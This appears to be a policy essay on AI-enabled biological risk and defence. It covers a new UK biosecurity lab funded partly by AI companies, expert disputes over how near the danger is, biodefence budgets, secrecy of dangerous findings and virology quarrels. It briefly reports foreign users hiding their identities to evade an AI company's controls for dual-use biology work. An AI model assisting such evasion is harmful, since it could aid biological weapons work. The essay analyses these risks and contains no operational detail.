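The lab's largest private supporters make the models it may have to defend people against. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that people could use AI to make deadly pathogens, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Readers may reasonably ask whether companies that see this danger in their own products should also supply the defence.

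Donors can influence an organisation without giving it instructions. A lab that needs its credits renewed may avoid criticising the company that supplies them. It may also choose projects that suit a chatbot over cheaper measures such as air filters. The companies can cite the lab as evidence that they take the risk seriously, whether or not it achieves anything. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. This is a good reason to publish the terms of the companies' support, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

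However, defenders have good reason to want these models, because vaccine research needs some of the dual-use information that the public versions often withhold. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all check users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. A British vaccine researcher might find it hard to pass three companies' checks alone, but the lab could arrange access for many researchers at once. Refusing the offer would leave researchers worse equipped without making the models any less dangerous.

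This is a strong argument for giving the lab access, but with enough cash the lab could buy whichever model worked best instead of depending on gifts. Defenders may also need other tools more than frontier models. UKHSA's existing AI tools include ones for studying drug resistance in tuberculosis and for predicting which bird flu strains might infect people. OpenAI's biodefence programme had published no results by early December. Basecamp's specialised models could be as valuable to the lab as the credits.

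The lab also has to consider what happens if it loses access. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Similar controls during an outbreak could stop the lab's work when Britain most needed it, and OpenAI would not be a safe backup, because it is American too. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said when the package came out that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The lab could reduce the risk by keeping a good open-weight model on its own computers, where no company or foreign government could switch it off. Such a model would probably be some months behind the best private ones.

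### What the government has not decided

When the government announced the lab, it did not name a director, site or start date, or say how long the £100 million would have to last. The lab would have £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten.

None of these details appears to have emerged by early December. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from 9 November, the trade association techUK welcomed a specialised organisation for AI biosecurity but gave no new information about who would run it. Six weeks is a short time to set up a new institution, and finding a good director may take months.

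The lab's governance rules matter more than its site. The Cabinet Office has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but has not said what the committee can decide or whether employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can join it. The government also has yet to publish rules on conflicts of interest, or on whether the lab's scientists can report a danger they find in a donor's model. These rules would be easier to settle before the lab starts to rely on the companies' credits.

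## Obstacles within the biosecurity field

Project Glasswing could start quickly because its partners already had security teams, money and their own products to repair. Helping defenders in biology is harder. Biologists disagree about how near the danger is, few customers pay for protection against it, and researchers can't openly share some of what they find. Few people know both AI and biology well, and years of argument over risky virus research have left scientists suspicious of each other.

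### How near the danger is

Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that AI adds much to the danger of biological attacks. He has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems that design proteins. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes his essay on the subject at length. Wilke accepts that somebody may eventually cause some harm with an AI-designed agent, but he expects damage on the scale of a bombing, with at most a few thousand deaths. He is "quite confident" that, for at least a few decades, nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions.

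Wilke mainly argues that viruses face trade-offs that AI can't remove. Common influenza infects the upper airways and spreads easily, while H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes people sicker but limits its spread. He sees no reason to think AI could design viruses that avoid such limits without long, expensive experiments that nobody has done, and he compares the belief that it could to religion.

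Others doubt the danger for practical reasons. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), designing a protein is simpler than designing a virus or bacterium that can copy itself. eurydicelives, in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, points out that an attacker would have to complete many steps, several of which fail more than 10% of the time. If a project had 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of failing, about 12% of attempts would succeed at every step on the first try (0.9²⁰). An attacker could repeat a failed step, but each repeat takes time and adds to the risk of getting caught. Experienced laboratory workers interviewed for Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* agreed that AI lowers some barriers, but described several others that help explain why successful attacks are so rare.

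In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, a trained virologist and its own laboratories, but its biological weapons failed. It turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995. Sceptics can argue that money and training were not enough to make a working biological weapon. People who worry about AI told The Irish Times that AI might lower the barriers for the next such group.

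Wilke gives good reason to doubt that an AI-designed virus will end civilisation soon, but his argument is less reassuring about smaller disasters. The trade-off he describes has exceptions. Smallpox, for example, killed about three in ten of the people who caught it and still spread for centuries. Wilke also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than Covid-19, but a government could reasonably spend a great deal to prevent a second Covid-19, even if it was sure that civilisation would survive.

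Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion that experts in one field after another have underestimated AI. He gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in October that AI would probably need until 2050 to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Smith says AI solved it within weeks. Even if that is true, mathematicians can check a proof without laboratory experiments, and Smith concedes that models trained on small amounts of biological data soon stop improving. But he suspects that the existing literature contains dangerous combinations of findings that no one has read widely enough to notice. AI companies are also buying biological data, and robotic laboratories to produce more.

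There is more direct evidence that assessments in this field go out of date quickly. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions reviewed the literature in December 2024 and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high risk" level. Both judgements can be right, since OpenAI was looking ahead to its next models. But experts have also overestimated AI's effect, expecting far more novices with AI to finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial than actually did.

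Jason Kaelber, who wrote the War on the Rocks article on AI-designed viruses and also studies how natural viruses jump between species, takes a position between Wilke's and Smith's. He thinks extreme predictions of doom encourage unrealistic policies, while dismissive experts, of whom he names Wilke and David Bellamy, encourage complacency. He expects AI to alter known viruses rather than invent new ones, so he thinks the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes.

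This leads Kaelber to prioritize supply chains and known viruses. He argues that synthetic DNA is the best material to control because it is the only one laboratories buy that points to a particular virus. Laboratories worldwide use the other materials for ordinary medicine and industry. If countries fail to screen DNA orders and keep synthesis machines from people who might misuse them, he would consider export controls on the machines. The evidence so far fits his view better than either extreme, since the viruses that Stanford researchers made from AI designs were all close relatives of a known one.

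Nobody knows whether a model needs data on a particular dangerous virus to recreate it or could work it out from data on viruses in general, a question Allison Berke of RAND raised in Scientific American. If the model needs the specific data, developers can protect the public by leaving those data out of its training, as Evo 2's developers tried to do, but that safeguard is much weaker if the model can extrapolate from other viruses.

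Experts also disagree about whom to worry about. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's threat reduction agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. Hersman and Nelson welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but think the field concentrates too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. Much of the published evidence has the same bias because it comes from tests with novices.

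Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, proposes building several layers of defence before anyone has proved that AI can enable an attack. Governments can build some of these defences without settling that question. Wilke wants disease surveillance, vaccination, cleaner indoor air and research into faster vaccines, and Smith recommends most of these too. Smith found that the futurist Ramez Naam hardly changed his mind when they argued about the danger, but agreed with him much more once they discussed solutions.

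Biologists who agree on air filters may still disagree about measures that would restrict their own work. Smith also wants the US government and AI companies to monitor every biology laboratory in the world, including the orders it receives. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away has little reason to accept that, or to accept an AI model that refuses ordinary research questions.

### Who pays for defence

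Most of the cost of biodefence falls on governments because companies have less commercial reason to pay for it than for software security. A software company that leaves serious flaws in its products may lose customers. Biodefence rarely has such customers, since nobody buys a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet, and a business that cleans its air also protects visitors who pay nothing for it.

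A company can also drop a vaccine for a common disease because another product is more profitable. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. A vaccine against a weapon that nobody may ever use is even harder to justify to shareholders.

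In the United States, much of the money for new countermeasures comes from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the health department. For 2026, Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposals to cut BARDA's budget by about $361 million, or roughly 36%, and to take $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished countermeasures for emergencies. It slightly increased both budgets instead, though people still cite the proposed cuts.

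Federal funding for vaccine development is not secure. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew about $500 million from mRNA vaccine projects at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). mRNA is the technology behind the first Covid-19 vaccines that most Americans received. A company that needs years to develop a vaccine has to consider whether Congress will fund BARDA each year and whether officials will still want that type of vaccine.

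The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December. A House committee approved its version of the health budget in June. According to *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the bill would cut $44 million from BARDA's parent agency and increase funding for Project BioShield and the national stockpile of medical supplies. It would also cut $237 million from the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would get $184 million more for preparedness and emerging threats, but its total budget would fall by $1 billion to $8.1 billion.

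The House committee is in effect moving money from hospitals to products such as vaccines. The country may end up with more vaccines but fewer people ready to give them or to notice the first unusual cases.

The Senate committee released its version on 16 November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends about $210 billion in base discretionary funding for the three departments and related agencies, compared with $189.3 billion in the House bill. These totals are a poor guide to biodefence funding, but the two chambers have a lot to negotiate. The Senate's separate foreign aid bill would make money for the vaccine coalition CEPI available for only one year and HIV funding available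 for five, although CEPI's projects also take years.

One remedy is for the government to create a market by promising to buy countermeasures, as in Project BioShield. The United States tried this on a large scale after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Federal spending on biodefence rose from roughly $700 million that year to about $4 billion the next. Much of the money went on protection against anthrax, and for about a decade a single anthrax vaccine accounted for nearly half of the national stockpile's budget. Companies made what the government had promised to buy, but officials bought protection against the previous attack, and an engineered virus would probably require different countermeasures.

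Moulange would like more biodefence tools to come from start-ups, because a company has to make something that customers will pay for. Investors have put $30 million into Valthos and $15 million into Red Queen Bio, two such start-ups. But their most likely large customer is still the government, so they too face unpredictable budgets. Where no market is possible, Moulange wants funders to check that vaccine developers and other defenders actually need a tool, let them try early versions, and measure whether it helps. That would waste less money, but the tools would still need funding.

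### Findings that stay dangerous

Security researchers can usually publish a software flaw once a patch exists, and this sometimes works in biology too. In 2025, according to Scientific American, Microsoft found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, and patches then reduced the weakness. Because suppliers could install an update, discussing the problem in public did more good than harm.

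Kevin Esvelt described a different case in the September post that Noahpinion quotes. A language model had combined knowledge from separate areas of biology and told him about a form of biological weapon that he hadn't known was possible. No company can release a patch against such a weapon. Esvelt responsibly withheld the details, but as a result other biologists, including Wilke, can't judge whether the idea would work or point out any flaws, and Esvelt can't defend it.

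Peer review has the same problem. Reviewers normally need the full methods and data to decide whether a result is sound, and other laboratories need them to repeat the work. Guerra told The Irish Times that a study of whether AI can help someone build a new influenza virus is often "not possible or advisable". The experiments that would best settle the argument between Wilke and Smith are therefore among those researchers should not do, so both sides have to rely on evidence from safer substitutes.

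Secrecy also makes it hard to interpret real cases, such as the five that Anthropic disclosed in September without naming the users' countries. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern were supporting dual-use research and routinely evading the company's controls, but did not think they showed that a biological attack was imminent.

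Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' connections and their funding. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, objects that the users hid their identities, which conscientious scientists would not do. Hiding their identities is a good reason to refuse them service but weaker evidence of a weapons programme, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve would have to do the same even for harmless work.

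When companies can't show their evidence, some people assume they are exaggerating. Kaelber notes that critics have dismissed warnings from AI insiders as a hoax or a marketing stunt. Keeping more research secret would also slow useful work. Gavi points out that Evo 2's developers released its code and technical details so that other scientists could build on it, and that this made its use harder to control.

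A partial remedy is to let trusted reviewers see the full evidence and publish only their conclusions, as SecureBio did with the unredacted section of Anthropic's risk report. Scientific journals could treat dangerous papers the same way. But readers would have to trust the reviewers, who mostly come from a small group of people already worried about the subject. A reviewer who disagrees with the company may also be unable to explain why without revealing something dangerous. Including a qualified sceptic such as Wilke would make the conclusions more convincing, particularly if he changed his mind.

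Someone would also have to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish. Scientists, companies and governments could each reasonably claim that role, and in the United States several agencies would share the responsibility.

### Too few people who know both fields

A person assessing biological risk from AI has to understand both what a model can do and whether a laboratory could act on its answers. The evidence that such people are scarce is mostly indirect. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Commission have all turned to the same organisation, SecureBio.

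Many biologists have also had little chance to learn about the best models. Moulange wrote in October 2025 that academics were unusually sceptical of AI, and that even those who used it often had basic accounts, which left them without reasoning models for months. Government scientists faced slow procurement and old computer systems. Many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. OpenAI's Rosalind programme has since improved access for some of them.

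Moulange proposes giving government experts access to the newest models before other users, and running randomised trials with expert defenders like the ones researchers have run with novices. The trials are a particularly good idea because they would show whether AI helps defenders, but they would take up the time of specialists who are already in short supply. Access helps only people who already know enough biology to check the models' answers, and training more of them takes years. Meanwhile, the new British lab, AI companies and testing organisations will probably compete for the same candidates.

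### Old quarrels over virus research

Some virologists change viruses in the laboratory to learn how they might become more dangerous to people. They argue that this work helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics argue that an accident could start one. The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

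The US government took a firmer position in July 2026 with a policy on high-risk research. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the policy replaced several older frameworks with a single set of rules based on an experiment's possible consequences rather than a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify and manage the riskiest work before the government funds it. The focus on consequences suits AI design tools, since a virus altered with them may not appear on any list. However, the policy excludes most purely computational work, so it applies mainly when someone tries to make what a computer has designed.

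In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy as a prohibition on turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. He has campaigned against risky virology for years, so this is a partisan reading. He doubts that today's models could design a virus that spreads efficiently between people, because too little data exists to train them, and notes that only 16 of the 285 AI-designed viruses that the Stanford team built worked. He still wants tighter control of laboratories because he thinks human scientists are dangerous enough without AI.

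The old quarrel affected reactions to Anthropic's five cases. In the journal *Science*'s coverage, as Wain-Hobson describes it, people with security or public health backgrounds tended to be alarmed, while academics tended to play the cases down. Kristian Andersen, a co-author of an early paper arguing that the Covid-19 virus was not engineered, called the work "just basic research". One of the scientists interviewed worried that companies such as Anthropic could now decide which research should go on and shut down the rest.

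That worry deserves an answer even from people who think Anthropic was right in these cases, because scientists did not choose the company to judge research. But Anthropic has to decide what its own model will help with, and it will keep using its own judgement until a public body sets the rules.

Most virologists have said little in public about the cases, according to Wain-Hobson. Marc Eloit, who has retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, is an exception. He saw nothing in Anthropic's examples that people couldn't have done without AI, but thought AI would put the methods within reach of more people and might reveal new ways to make a virus more harmful. Governments would benefit from measured judgements like this from people who know the work, but scientists who expect to be publicly attacked whatever they conclude may prefer to keep quiet.

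National security experts are much more willing to give an opinion. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows how seriously that profession takes the danger, but it can't replace the opinions of virologists, who know more about what is difficult in the laboratory.

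Distrust would also make an outbreak harder to control. Esvelt worries that the public is losing faith in institutions such as the CDC, which would have to persuade people to take a vaccine or wear a respirator. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The Irish Times that "one screw-up" would destroy whatever trust people still have in science and medicine, and that recovery would take years.

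Clear rules that apply to everyone could ease some of this suspicion. Scientists would know in advance which experiments the government will not fund, and critics would have less reason to suspect that virologists were approving each other's work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that access programmes for AI could build on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous biological material. Those rules are familiar and tested in practice, but they were written for samples and may not cover dangerous requests to an AI model.

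The July policy depends on people predicting what an experiment might lead to, and virologists and their critics have argued about such predictions for years. If reviewers are too cautious, they will also block research that vaccine developers need. Because the policy works through federal funding, it cannot restrict privately funded laboratories or foreign researchers like those Anthropic suspected of working with states of concern.
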